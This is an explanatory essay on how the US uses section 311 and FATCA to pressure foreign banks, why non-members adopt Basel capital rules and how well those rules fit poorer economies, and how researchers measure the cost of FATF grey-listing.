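Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets the US Treasury cut a foreign bank off from dollar payments. The Treasury has delegated the power to FinCEN. FinCEN's proposal against the Swiss bank MBaer, published in the Federal Register (2026), sets out the procedure:

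1. FinCEN chooses a target, which can be a whole country, one or more foreign financial institutions, a class of transactions or a type of account.
2. It consults the secretary of state and the attorney general and decides whether "reasonable grounds exist for concluding" that the target is "of primary money laundering concern". For a bank, it must weigh how far criminals use the bank, how much legitimate business the bank does, and whether the action would be enough to guard against laundering.
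3. It picks from five special measures. The first four make American banks keep records, collect information and report on the target. The fifth prohibits or restricts correspondent accounts.
4. Before using the fifth measure, it must consult the Fed and consider whether other countries have acted, the burden on American banks, the effect on the payment system and legitimate business, and American foreign policy.
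5. It publishes the finding with a proposed rule, takes comments and may then issue a final rule.

The test is easy to meet because FinCEN needs only reasonable grounds, may rely on evidence it does not publish, and makes the finding before any court has heard the bank. A proposal under the fifth measure also affects other countries' banks, since American banks would have to screen their remaining correspondent accounts for payments involving the target. The target could not simply route dollars through a bank in a neighbouring country.

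The Treasury used the power early on to back a FATF decision. In December 2002, a year after the FATF called for countermeasures against Nauru, the Treasury named the island a primary money-laundering concern, and FinCEN proposed the fifth measure the following April. Nauru abolished its shell banks, and the FATF took it off the blacklist in 2005. FinCEN withdrew the finding in 2008 without having issued a final rule.

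In September 2005 FinCEN made the same finding against Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau that it accused of handling North Korea's illicit money. Depositors withdrew about a third of the bank's deposits within days. Macau's government took over the bank and froze about $25 million of North Korean funds. Even after Washington agreed to release the money in 2007 as part of nuclear talks, commercial banks still refused to handle it, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York eventually had to help move it to Russia.

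ABLV was Latvia's third-largest bank when FinCEN proposed the fifth measure against it in February 2018. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and ten days later the European Central Bank declared the bank failing or likely to fail, according to EnterpriseAM's *How correspondent banking works* (2026). The proposal did not yet have legal force. The National Law Review's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) says that a sanctions listing, unlike a proposal, blocks the target's property at once, but that prudent banks will not wait for a final rule.

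Latvia, which has no seat in the FATF, then banned its banks from serving certain shell companies and sharply reduced their business with foreign depositors. MONEYVAL published a critical evaluation of Latvia that same summer, so the country was also trying to stay off the grey list. Because the American action and the evaluation both pressed Latvia to make these changes, it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

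A bank can challenge a US rule in court, but a ruling in its favor may come too late. In 2015, FBME, a Tanzanian bank that did most of its business in Cyprus, persuaded an American judge to block the first final rule against it. By then, the Cypriot authorities had taken over its branches in Cyprus. The court upheld a revised rule in 2017.

### Mexico, Switzerland, Cambodia and the Gulf since 2025

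In June 2025 FinCEN issued orders banning American financial institutions from sending funds to, or receiving funds from, three Mexican firms: the banks CIBanco, with over $7 billion in assets, and Intercam, with over $4 billion, and the broker Vector, which managed nearly $11 billion. It used a power that Congress created in 2024, which lets it act by order without first proposing a rule. Milbank's *Landmark FinCEN Orders Prohibit Fund Transfers Involving Three Mexican Financial Institutions* (2025) explains that the test is the same as in section 311, except that the money-laundering concern must be linked to illicit opioid trafficking.

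The US Treasury's *Takes First Actions Under FEND Off Fentanyl Act* describes fairly small sums. CIBanco allegedly processed $2.1 million in payments to Chinese suppliers of chemicals used to make fentanyl, and an employee allegedly helped open an account to launder $10 million for a cartel member. These examples may be only part of the evidence, but Mexico's finance ministry complained that Washington had not shared proof. Mexico's regulator still took over the management of all three firms within days. The Treasury postponed the ban twice, the second time to 20 October 2025, and in April 2026 FinCEN changed its order to allow CIBanco's liquidation. Mexico is a full member of both the FATF and the Basel Committee, but neither membership gave it a say in the US action.

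Switzerland is also a member of both. Its regulator, FINMA, ordered MBaer's liquidation in early February 2026 but could not carry out the order while the bank appealed. FINMA (2026) had found that 98% of the assets MBaer had recently received came from high-risk clients. FinCEN published its proposal on 26 February, and the bank dropped its appeal the next day. Swissinfo credits the proposal with bringing the bank down, and the timing supports that, although the bank would probably have closed eventually if it had lost in court.

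The fifth measure works less well on a business that can operate without ordinary banks. In October 2025 FinCEN issued a final rule against Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that it accuses of laundering money for North Korean hackers and online scammers, partly in cryptocurrency. According to FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group* (2026), the group's payment firm lost its Cambodian licence, but by November several of its branches had replaced their signs with those of a company called H-Pay. In June 2026 FinCEN proposed extending the rule to H-Pay and any other successor. The rule still hurt the business, since H-Pay suffered a bank run and had to defer repaying depositors.

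FinCEN has also become more precise in choosing targets. Cooley's *FinCEN’s NPRM Signals an Expanded Use of Section 311* describes a proposal that covers only transactions involving ten Mexican gambling establishments. In August 2026 FinCEN proposed cutting off the five United Arab Emirates (UAE) branches of Egypt's state-owned Banque Misr, saying they had processed about $1.8 billion for companies possibly linked to Iran. The rating agency Fitch expected little harm to the parent, because the branches account for under 5% of its assets. On 2 December FinCEN made a similar proposal against the UAE branches of Pakistan's United Bank Limited, as Lawder, Shahid and Maccioni report in *US Treasury moves to block UAE branches of Pakistan's United Bank Limited*. Both bank proposals are part of a campaign to make Iran stop attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz and give up any nuclear ambitions.

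### A 30% tax that made governments sign

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010 uses access to American investments instead of access to dollar accounts. It asks foreign banks to find their American customers and report their accounts to the US tax authority, the IRS. If a bank refuses, whoever pays it American interest or dividends must withhold 30%. A foreign bank with $500 million of American bonds paying 4% would lose:

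30% × 4% × $500m = $6m a year

As Congress wrote it, the law also taxed the proceeds of sales, so selling those bonds would have cost the bank another $150 million. The Treasury later shelved that part. A bank could avoid the tax by giving up American assets, but then it could hardly serve customers who wanted to invest in the world's largest capital market.

Many banks couldn't comply because bank-secrecy or data-protection law at home forbade them to send customers' details to a foreign government. Their governments solved this by signing agreements with the United States. Under the most common model, banks report to their own tax authority, which passes the data to the IRS, and banks that follow the local rules avoid the 30% withholding tax. Britain signed first, in 2012, and more than 100 jurisdictions followed. Some of these governments also receive data on their own taxpayers' American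 accounts, though less than they send.

The United States imposed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act on foreign banks without going through a standard-setting committee. Its threat to tax US payments to banks that didn't report their American customers was so effective that it rarely had to collect the tax. The law also hurt people who had no say in it. Some European banks refused to serve "accidental Americans", who hold US citizenship because they were born there but have lived elsewhere nearly all their lives. Other governments used the law as a model for the automatic exchange of tax data, but the United States has not joined that system on the same terms.

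### Three theories of financial power

In *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001), the political scientist Beth Simmons describes a dominant financial centre, in practice the United States, that changes its rules for its own reasons. How a rule then spreads depends on whether other countries gain by copying it and whether the dominant centre suffers if they don't. Banks with solid capital can borrow more cheaply, so foreign regulators have some reason to copy capital rules. With money laundering, a country can profit from lax rules while the harm falls on New York, so the dominant centre has to apply pressure. This explains well why the FATF needs a blacklist and the Basel Committee does not, but it explains less well why Japan had to be pressured over capital rules in 1987.

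Daniel Drezner, in *All Politics Is Global* (2007), gives the European Union equal weight with the United States because both have huge internal markets. When the two agree and most other countries do too, a common standard spreads easily. When the two agree but many others object, they write the standard in a club that excludes the objectors and press them to adopt it. Drezner calls these club standards, and the FATF is one of his examples. If the United States and the EU disagree, his theory predicts rival standards or standards that exist only on paper.

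In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that a state with legal power over a network hub can watch the traffic or shut others out. Payments run through a few such hubs, including the New York banks that clear dollars. After the 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained payment data from SWIFT, and in 2012 the EU, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. A state also needs suitable institutions to exploit a hub, and the United States has section 311 and FinCEN. Farrell and Newman's argument can explain how a proposal with no legal force destroyed ABLV in ten days, whereas Simmons and Drezner mainly study how rules spread between countries.

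### Is the committee only a front?

On a cynical view, a multilateral standard is American power with a committee in front. The record supports part of this.

| Case | Does American power explain it? |
|---|---|
| 1988 Basel accord | Mostly. Talks stalled until the US-UK proposal, though Japan still won its concession on shares. |
| Consolidated supervision | Mostly. Congress acted in 1991 and the Basel Committee in 1992. |
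| Nauru's shell banks | Partly. The FATF had called for countermeasures first, and the Treasury added the threat to dollar accounts. |
| Basel II, the 2004 capital accord | Poorly. American regulators required it only for their largest banks, but the EU applied it to all its banks and many non-members adopted it. |
| EU checks on grey-listed countries | No. European law imposes them, and the FATF itself does not ask for them. |
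| Disclosure of who owns American companies | No, at first. The FATF's poor rating in 2016 helped reformers pass a disclosure law in 2021. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies from it. |

The claim explains how standards begin, and the few cases where someone must hurt a bank badly, better than it explains how most countries come to apply the standards day to day. FinCEN can ruin a bank in Riga, but it cannot check the laws of 200 jurisdictions every few years. The United States also needs the other large centres to adopt the same rules, because customers turned away in New York could otherwise go to London or Frankfurt. Those centres can therefore bargain, as Japan did over its banks' shareholdings. The last row of the table is the best evidence for the cynics, because it suggests that the United States can leave a standard that no longer suits the government of the day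 and bear the consequences, which few other countries could do.

### Signs of overuse

In 2016 Jack Lew, then Treasury secretary, warned that overusing sanctions could drive business away from the American financial system. Farrell and Newman expect the same, because states that fear being shut out of a hub have a reason to build another. Russia started its own bank-messaging system in 2014, and China launched a renminbi payment system in 2015. In 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up a company, INSTEX, to trade with Iran without dollars, but it completed only one transaction and closed in 2023.

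These systems have barely weakened the dollar's position so far. On a Federal Reserve index of international use that EnterpriseAM cites, the dollar scores 64.9, the euro 23.9 and the renminbi 3.1. Not every alternative is a reaction to sanctions. The African Export-Import Bank wants to link its payment system to Egypt's mainly because converting through dollars is slow and expensive. The index could stay high for years while countries that fear American action move their trade away from the dollar, so shifts in those countries' trade would be a better early warning than the dollar's overall share.

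Washington's conduct may weaken the standards sooner than rival payment systems do. A government that accepts the FATF's rules expects its banks to be less likely to lose access to dollars. The FATF removed the UAE from the grey list in February 2024, yet by the end of 2026 FinCEN had proposed cutting off branches of two foreign banks there. Both cases came out of a campaign against Iran, although FinCEN's defenders can argue that the payments it describes show the removal was premature. If American foreign policy decides which banks lose access to dollars, a finance minister has less to gain from passing a FATF evaluation.

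## Why countries outside the Basel Committee adopt its capital rules, and how well the rules fit

Many countries outside the Basel Committee have adopted its capital rules, usually in an older, simpler or altered version. They have done so even though no blacklist punishes a country for weak capital rules and most banks based in non-member countries will never apply to open a branch in New York.

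### What non-members have adopted

Basel I, the 1988 accord, gives each kind of asset a fixed risk weight. Basel II, from 2004, added capital against operational risk, meaning losses from fraud, computer failures and lawsuits, and let approved banks set some weights with their own statistical models. After the 2007–2009 financial crisis the Committee wrote Basel III, which requires more and better capital and adds limits that don't depend on risk weights. Its final package, from 2017, also limits banks' use of their own models.

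*The Basel framework in 100 jurisdictions* (Hohl, Sison and colleagues, 2018) is the widest survey of which Basel rules non-members use, but it is now more than eight years old. All 100 non-members surveyed in May 2018 had some version of the risk-weighted capital ratio, but uptake of the other rules was patchy.

| Rule | What it guards against | Basel version | Own domestic rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
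| Risk-weighted capital ratio | Losses larger than the owners' money | 100 (60 Basel III, 10 Basel II, 30 Basel I) | 0 | 0 |
| Large exposures | Lending too much to one borrower | 52 (14 in the latest version) | 39 | 9 |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Running out of cash within a month | 54 | 27 | 19 |
| Leverage ratio | Too many assets for the capital, whatever their weights | 16 | 4 | 80 |
| Net stable funding ratio | Paying for long loans with short-term money | 15 | 1 | 84 |

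The figure of 60 overstates Basel III's reach. It includes 23 European countries that follow EU law, which made Basel III compulsory. Of the other 77 countries, 37 had adopted it, or just under half. In the Americas, only 6 of 23 countries had. Hohl and colleagues also counted a country under Basel III once it had the new definition of capital, the new minimum ratios and at least two of the methods for measuring risk, so 46 of the 60 qualified without a leverage ratio.

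In the same survey, 97 of the 100 countries had altered the capital rules for some or all of their banks when adopting them. According to *Basel III*, by the regulatory tracker RegAlert, emerging-market supervisors adopt the rules on their own schedules, often with local changes for state borrowers, foreign currency and Islamic finance.

### Why they adopt

Emily Jones and her co-authors studied ten countries and the West African monetary union in *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020) and found four main reasons for adopting Basel rules. Politicians want to attract foreign capital and think the rules reassure investors. Local banks want to open branches abroad and need foreign supervisors to trust their home regulator. Bank supervisors don't want to seem backward when they meet foreign colleagues who already use the standards. IMF and World Bank staff recommend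 the rules and help to draft them.

Survey answers from regulators support this. The World Bank and Basel Committee's *Proportionality in bank regulation and supervision* (2021) draws on replies from 90 jurisdictions between February and June 2020. Some had adopted the full rules, or stricter ones, to help their banks get or keep correspondent accounts, or to satisfy foreign supervisors or rating agencies. Others mentioned pressure from their region or their peers. Correspondent accounts mattered most to respondents in sub-Saharan Africa, East Asia and the Pacific, and low-income countries. This is about as close as the evidence comes to meeting the cost test from the first section, because these officials expected their banks to lose something if the rules looked weak. But jurisdictions that went beyond the minimum also named the resilience of their own banks as a key reason, which is persuasion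 rather than pressure, though it is also the answer a regulator would want to give.

In *Bank Regulation and Supervision Ten Years after the Global Financial Crisis*, Anginer, Bertay and colleagues (2019) used a World Bank survey of 160 jurisdictions and found that a country was more likely to adopt Basel III if others in its region had. Peer pressure could explain this, but so could shared crises, shared trading partners and, in the EU, shared laws.

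EU law gives countries outside the Committee a further reason to adopt its rules. A European bank that lends to a bank in a country whose supervision the European Commission has not recognised as equivalent must treat the loan like a loan to an ordinary company, which usually requires more capital. The Commission's judgement therefore affects what banks in that country pay to borrow from European banks.

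### Three adopters and Ethiopia

Pakistan started phasing in Basel III in 2013, the year Committee members were due to begin. Its largest banks, such as United Bank Limited, have long had branches in the Gulf, where host supervisors must decide how much to rely on the State Bank of Pakistan. Kenyan banks such as KCB and Equity own subsidiaries across East Africa, and Kenyan governments have wanted to make Nairobi an international financial centre. Kenya's central bank requires a total capital ratio of 14.5%, well above the Basel minimum.

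Ghana combined parts of Basel II and Basel III in a directive that took effect in 2019. It did so during an IMF programme and a clean-up that cut the number of banks by about a third. The government also wanted Ghana to become a financial centre for West Africa. The banking crisis at home might have led to tougher rules even without outside pressure, so Ghana is a weaker example of that pressure than Pakistan.

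Ethiopia kept a version of Basel I. It let in no foreign banks, its own banks did not seek to expand abroad, and the state used the biggest one, the Commercial Bank of Ethiopia, to finance dams and factories at low interest rates. Ethiopian banks did not need to reassure foreign investors, because foreigners could not buy them. Jones's four reasons for adopting the newer rules were all weak in Ethiopia, and ignoring those rules did the country no obvious harm.

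In 2024 the Ethiopian government had to recapitalise the Commercial Bank of Ethiopia after state companies had failed for years to repay their loans. Basel III would probably not have prevented this, because a loan that the government guarantees in its own currency can get the same risk weight as the government's own debt, which is normally zero. In December 2024 parliament voted to admit foreign banks. If Jones and her co-authors are right, this should lead the country to move towards Basel III.

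### One small bank under two rulebooks

A hypothetical bank has 100 of assets and 6 of capital. It holds 30 in its own government's bonds, 40 in loans to small firms and 30 in home mortgages, each for about 70% of the home's value.

Under the 1988 accord, a supervisor can give the government bonds a weight of zero, small-firm loans count in full, and mortgages count at half:

risk-weighted assets = 0 × 30 + 1.0 × 40 + 0.5 × 30 = 55, so the ratio is 6 ÷ 55 = 10.9%

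The final Basel III text keeps the zero for government bonds. Loans to small firms can drop to 75%, and mortgages at this loan-to-value level to 30%. The bank also needs capital for operational risk, which for a bank this small is 12% of an adjusted measure of its income. If that measure is 3, the charge is 0.36, and multiplying by 12.5 (the inverse of 8%) turns it into 4.5 of risk-weighted assets:

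risk-weighted assets = 0 + 0.75 × 40 + 0.30 × 30 + 4.5 = 43.5, so the ratio is 6 ÷ 43.5 = 13.8%

A small-firm loan gets the 75% weight only if the bank lends the firm no more than €1 million and, unless the supervisor sets another test, no more than 0.2% of the bank's retail loans. If this bank's 40 of small-firm loans are $40 million, the 0.2% limit is $80,000 per borrower, and loans above it get a weight of 85%. A mortgage gets the 30% weight only if the bank has a claim on the home that it can enforce in court and proof that the borrower can repay. Where few people have land titles or payslips, many mortgages fail these conditions and get a weight of 75%.

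| | Basel I | Basel III, conditions met | Basel III, conditions not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-firm loans (40) | 40 | 30 | 34 |
| Mortgages (30) | 15 | 9 | 22.5 |
| Operational risk | none | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Risk-weighted assets | 55 | 43.5 | 61 |
| Bank's ratio | 10.9% | 13.8% | 9.8% |
| Ratio it needs | 8% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Capital for 100 of new small-firm loans | 8.0 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| Capital for 100 of new mortgages | 4.0 | 3.2 | 7.9 |

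Basel III raises the required ratio by adding a buffer of 2.5% to the 8% minimum. A bank that dips into the buffer may stay open but must limit its dividends and bonuses.

If the conditions are met, the bank needs the same capital for small-firm loans as before, since the lower risk weight and the higher capital ratio cancel out, while mortgages need about a fifth less. This gives the bank a slight incentive to shift its lending towards housing. If the conditions are not met, the same bank with the same borrowers falls short of its buffer. To get back to 10.5%, it must raise about 0.4 of new capital or cut its small-firm loans by about 4.5, which is more than a tenth.

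The leverage ratio changes nothing for this bank, because Basel III requires capital of at least 3% of total assets and the bank has 6%. Hohl and colleagues calculate that a 3% leverage ratio is a tighter limit than an 8% risk-weighted requirement only when the average risk weight is below 37.5%. A bank with two-thirds of its assets in government bonds would be below that level.

### Where the fit is poor

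Basel III's standard weights for company loans depend on credit ratings. A loan to a company with a top rating counts at 20% of its value, and one to an unrated company at 100%, or 85% if the company is small. In most poor countries hardly any company has a rating, so a bank needs the same capital for a loan to a well-run exporter as for a loan to a failing one. In countries that do not use ratings, Basel III lets banks count a loan to a sound company at 65%, but only if the company has securities listed on an exchange, which rules out most firms in Accra or Nairobi. Without ratings, the rules therefore distinguish safe companies from risky ones only about as well as Basel I did.

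The shortage of supervisors is a bigger problem. Anginer and colleagues found that bank supervision had become more complex since the crisis without a matching rise in the number, training or experience of supervisors. Banks' own risk models are the hardest part to supervise, because a bank that understates its borrowers' chance of default can hold less capital. Of the 60 Basel III jurisdictions that Hohl and colleagues surveyed, 40 let banks use models for at least one kind of risk. The leverage ratio and a limit on how far models can reduce required capital both contain the damage from a bad model, but ten of the 40 had neither. A country with few trained supervisors would do better to forbid models, and 20 of the 60 did.

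For a concentrated economy, the weakest part of the standards is the zero risk weight on government bonds. If a government restructures its debt and the bonds lose a fifth of their value, the bank in the example loses 6, which is all its capital. Ghana came close to this in December 2022, when the government stopped paying most of its foreign creditors and asked holders of its domestic bonds, including the banks, to accept lower interest and later repayment. Ghana's banks had put much of their money into those bonds, which required no capital for credit risk. The central bank had to suspend its 3% buffer, cutting the required capital ratio from 13% to 10%. The Basel Committee considered changing the weight on government debt before it finished Basel III in 2017, but its members could not agree.

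Ghana's supervisors were free to set a risk weight above zero on government bonds, but copying the Basel standard made the mistake of using zero easier to defend. A finance ministry that needs buyers for its bonds can point out that the Committee's own members use the zero weight.

### Small firms, power stations and trade

Critics worry most that the standards will reduce the credit poor countries need to grow. The example suggests only a modest effect on lending to small firms. A 2019 FSB evaluation similarly found no material and lasting harm to such lending in general, although the banks with the least capital beforehand slowed their lending in some places. But the evaluation covered mostly large economies. Where banks are almost the only source of credit, a firm that loses a loan has little chance of borrowing elsewhere.

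The concern that Basel III discourages infrastructure lending is harder to dismiss. Its standard weight for a loan to a single project, such as a power station that will repay from its own sales, is 130% until the project is running. Including the capital conservation buffer, a loan of 100 needs 13.7 of capital, compared with 8 under Basel I. In 2018 the FSB judged that post-crisis reforms mattered less for infrastructure finance than economic conditions and government policy did. No country had yet applied the 130% weight, so the FSB's evaluation provides little evidence about its effect.

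In trade finance, the capital a bank needs can depend on the rules a foreign bank follows. Suppose a London bank guarantees a letter of credit of 100 that a bank in Accra has issued for an import. Basel I and Basel III both count a fifth of the guarantee, or 20. Basel I gives short-term claims on banks a weight of 20%, so the London bank needs 0.32 of capital. Basel III sorts unrated banks into three grades, with weights of 20%, 50% and 150% for short-term trade claims, so the London bank needs 0.42, 1.05 or 3.15. Only a bank that meets and discloses its own supervisor's capital requirements and buffers can get the best grade, which gives the bank in Accra a reason to want rules that London recognises. In 2011, after complaints on behalf of low-income countries, the Committee also dropped a rule that would have given many of these guarantees the higher weight of the importer's government.

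The calculations show which loans need more capital, but researchers have not measured well how much this has reduced lending in poorer countries. Most banks there hold more capital than the rules require, so they have room to absorb a higher risk weight without refusing a customer.

### Whether poorer countries need more capital

The opposite complaint is that the Basel minimum is too low for a poor country. Such a country's economy may depend on one or two exports, so many borrowers may fail together. Courts may take years to hand a defaulter's property to the bank, and the government may not have the money to rescue a failing bank. The Committee set its minimum for large international banks, whose loans are spread over many industries and countries.

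In the survey by Hohl and colleagues, 42 of the 100 non-members required more capital than the Basel minimum: 17 of the 30 under Basel I, 7 of the 10 under Basel II and 18 of the 60 under Basel III. Some required 15%. Higher minimums are easy to administer because supervisors can check a bank's capital ratio even if they cannot check its risk models.

Actual capital has changed less than the rules. Anginer and colleagues found that the average ratio at banks in rich OECD countries rose from 14.6% in 2010 to 18.7% in 2016, while the average in developing countries, which started higher, barely changed. By 2016 most developing regions had lower ratios than the rich countries. Part of the rich countries' gain came from lower risk weights, especially at the largest banks, so the true gap is probably smaller than it looks.

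A higher minimum also has costs. At 13% instead of 10.5%, the bank in the example would need 9.8 of capital for every 100 of small-firm loans instead of 7.9. Nor would a higher minimum protect against wrong risk weights. Argentina, which was not yet a Committee member, required 11.5% in the late 1990s, and many thought its banks were among the best supervised in the developing world. They collapsed in 2001 and 2002, when the government defaulted on its bonds and forced banks to convert dollar loans into pesos at a loss. For most poor countries, I would prioritize a realistic risk weight for government bonds over a higher ratio, though finance ministries will resist it.

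### What a supervisor can choose

SUERF, a European network of central bankers and economists, notes that countries do not have to apply the Basel framework to banks that are not internationally active. The Committee has never defined "internationally active", so supervisors outside it have wide freedom in applying the framework.

Full adoption is the easiest choice to explain to foreigners. It suits countries whose banks operate abroad or that have to follow the EU. But a small central bank that copies every rule will use scarce staff on risks its banks do not take. Global Solutions Initiative's *Mind the Gap* warns that off-the-shelf adoption brings substantial costs and risks, especially in the poorest countries, and that regulators go ahead partly because they worry about reputation and competition.

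Countries usually adopt selected parts of the rules. Of the jurisdictions in the 2020 survey by the World Bank and Basel Committee that tailored the rules, over 85% used a limited or simplified set of standards. A country whose banks hardly trade could, for instance, leave out the rules on trading losses. Of the 30 Basel I countries that Hohl and colleagues surveyed, 26 left these rules out. This is sensible as long as the supervisor checks that banks are not disguising their trading, for example by booking bonds bought for resale as long-term holdings.

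A supervisor can also sort banks into tiers, applying Basel III to large banks and simpler rules to small ones. One non-member in the 2018 survey applied Basel III to its universal banks and Basel I to most of its thrift and rural banks, which it also exempted from the leverage and liquidity ratios. About half the jurisdictions that tailored their rules in 2020 used tiers, but no low-income country did. Using tiers requires staff who can decide where each bank belongs, and banks will try to stay just below the threshold for the stricter rules. A supervisor with only a dozen simple banks will find it easier to apply one short rulebook to all of them.

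For such a country, a reasonable package would be standard risk weights instead of banks' own models, a risk weight above zero on government bonds, a leverage ratio, strict limits on lending to one borrower or to insiders, and a minimum capital ratio above 8%. Most countries outside the Committee have not adopted this package. Only 20 of the 100 had a leverage ratio in 2018, though it requires little more than a balance sheet. Foreign banks compare capital ratios and definitions of capital, which may be why countries adopted those first.

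Rich countries are also moving toward simpler rules for small banks. According to Mondaq, Britain plans a "Strong and Simple" regime for small domestic banks. Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025), a summary of a conference of officials and bankers, mentions a proposal from Germany's central bank to let small, simple banks rely on a leverage-based ratio. If members adopt simple rules for their small banks, non-members can copy them without looking lax.

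### The members' own record

The Committee's members promised to apply the final Basel III package from 1 January 2023. By 30 September 2026, three-quarters of them, excluding Russia, had published final rules, and 47% had brought the whole package into force (Basel Committee 2026). The new credit and operational-risk rules and the output floor were in force in about 85% of member jurisdictions, and the rules on trading losses in just over 40%. The output floor stops banks from using their own models to cut their total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard figure. Nearly all members have announced that their banks must comply by April 2027.

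Progress over the previous year was slow. The Basel Committee (2025) had put full implementation at just over 40%, while *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* (2025) put it at about a third and found that neither Turkey nor India had any of the revised rules in full effect. Members have also waited for one another. According to JD Supra, Britain moved its start date from January 2026 to January 2027 to see what the United States would do.

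The United States had still not finished adopting the new Basel rules at the beginning of December 2026. Regulators proposed a package on 19 March and took comments until 18 June. Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* (2026) explains that the rules would be compulsory only for the largest and most international banks, generally those with at least $700 billion in assets or a lot of business abroad. American banks would lose the right to use their own models for credit risk, so the proposal leaves out the output floor. The Basel part alone would raise the largest banks' common equity requirement by 1.4%, but with cuts to a surcharge on the biggest banks and changes to stress tests, the requirement would fall by 4.8% overall.

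A 2023 draft would instead have raised capital requirements, by 16% for the affected banks according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), or by up to 20% according to Portfolio's Hungarian report *Lazít a Fed* (2026). The banks lobbied hard against it. On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told a committee of Congress that she expected the new rules to be final soon. Portfolio reports that she meant before the end of the year, while EconoTimes says the Fed gave no date. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, has sued over the proposal, accusing Bowman of meeting secretly with Wall Street bosses to shape it. In November the Fed asked the court to dismiss the case as premature because the rules were still pending (Perera, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule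 Bias Suit Is Premature*, 2026).

Members also adapt the rules to their own economies. At the 2025 Eurofi conference, a central bank official said that Britain was adjusting the treatment of loans to small firms, infrastructure projects and companies without ratings, largely as the EU had done. Critics in poorer countries worry about the same kinds of loans. The American proposal leaves out the separate risk weights for project loans, so a bank in New York could treat a loan to an unfinished power station like any other company loan, while a bank in a non-member country that has copied the 2017 text in full must give it a risk weight of 130%.

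## Measuring whether a FATF listing costs a country money

The FATF's lists can force reform only if governments expect to lose something by staying on them. The usual explanation for that loss is market enforcement, or pressure from banks and investors who react to a listing. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that this works when the body grading the countries is credible and the countries compete for foreign money. Banks and investors then treat a listing as a sign of risk and move money elsewhere, which makes ignoring the FATF more expensive. She finds that the lists significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism.

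The argument is a causal chain, and each link needs its own evidence.

| Link | Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| From listing to bank reaction | Banks abroad treat a country's customers differently because of the list | Banks' decisions on accounts and payments before and after the listing |
| From bank reaction to lost finance | The country receives less money or pays more for it | Flows or borrowing costs, compared with what they would have been without the listing |
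| From lost finance to reform | Governments reform because of the loss | Faster reform where the loss is larger |

Most research looks for a fall in capital flows, because statistics on them are public and banks' decisions are not. New laws after a listing are weak evidence that banks reduced their business there or that the country lost finance, since a government may pass them only because it fears a loss.

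### Why the cost is hard to measure

The weaknesses that get a country listed can deter investors even without a listing, so a comparison of a listed country such as Haiti with an unlisted one such as Chile would include differences that existed long before the listing. Researchers therefore mostly compare each country with itself at other times and subtract whatever happened to all countries in the same period. The resulting estimate can still include the effects of anything else that went wrong in the listed country at about the same time, such as a coup or a banking crisis.

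Banks can also react early. A country's evaluation report normally comes out a year or more before the FATF puts the country on the grey list. Suppose a country usually receives foreign capital worth 10% of its quarterly GDP. Inflows fall to 8% in the three quarters before the listing, as bankers read the evaluation, and to 7% in the listing quarter and the three quarters after it:

average over the seven quarters = (3 × 8 + 4 × 7) ÷ 7 = 7.4, or 2.6 points below normal

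A study that looks only at the change on the listing date would find a loss of 1 point, while the country ends up 3 points below normal. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things.

Most countries on the FATF list are poor, and poor countries publish few quarterly statistics. A regression normally drops every quarter in which any of its variables is missing, so the sample tends to lose the countries that the FATF lists most often.

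Official figures also leave out money that moves through informal brokers or cryptocurrency, so a shift to those channels looks like a drop in inflows. They don't separate lawful from criminal money. If part of the drop is drug money, the FATF would count that part as a success.

### An estimate that rested on ten countries

Morse used BIS figures for 2010 to 2015 on cross-border bank liabilities, the money that banks in one country owe to banks and customers in another. She estimated that listed countries had about 14% less in these liabilities than they would have had otherwise (−0.157 on a logarithmic scale). That is a larger drop than the median country's 10% fall during the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009.

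The political scientists Devin Case-Ruchala and Mark Nance reran her analysis in 2024 and reproduced the estimate. They also found that it rested on 656 quarterly observations. The full data covered 47 listed countries, but only ten had enough data on inflation, public debt, interest rates and the regression's other variables to be included.

They then removed the extra variables but kept the same 656 observations, and the estimate hardly changed, at −0.148. Without those variables, the sample could again include all 47 listed countries, along with 88 that the FATF had never listed. On this larger sample of 2,680 observations, the estimate shrank to −0.029, or about 3%, and was no longer statistically significant.

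Case-Ruchala and Nance also objected to the standard regression method. When countries join a list at different dates, it partly compares newly listed countries with countries already on the list. Ethiopia was listed in February 2010 and Namibia in June 2011, so the regression would partly compare Namibia's finances with Ethiopia's, which might still have been weakened by Ethiopia's own listing. Case-Ruchala and Nance used a newer method that compares listed countries only with never-listed ones. In data from 2000 to 2020, they found that listing had no significant effect on bank liabilities, portfolio investment (foreign purchases of shares and bonds), foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

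Their work shows that the 14% depends on which countries are in the sample, but it does not show that listing is harmless. With the newer method, the estimate for quarterly bank liabilities was −0.10, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.43 to +0.23. This range runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a quarter, and the 14% lies well inside it. The −0.029 is much more precise, but it comes from the kind of regression that they criticise.

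### Capital flows as a share of GDP

In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) studied money entering 81 emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. The FATF had listed 28 of them. Many things can move capital, from American interest rates to a country's credit rating, and the variants and combinations of these gave 2,842 possible variables, far too many for an ordinary regression. Kida and Paetzold therefore used lasso, a machine-learning method that drops variables with little predictive power. They ran it once to find what predicts capital flows and again to find what predicts a listing, then controlled for every variable that either run kept.

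Inflows were lower by an estimated 7.6% of quarterly GDP from three quarters before a listing to three quarters after it, and by 4.8% when the window was one quarter on each side. For an economy with an annual GDP of $40 billion, the larger estimate is $760 million a quarter. Only about one in four emerging and developing countries had a worse quarterly fall during the global financial crisis.

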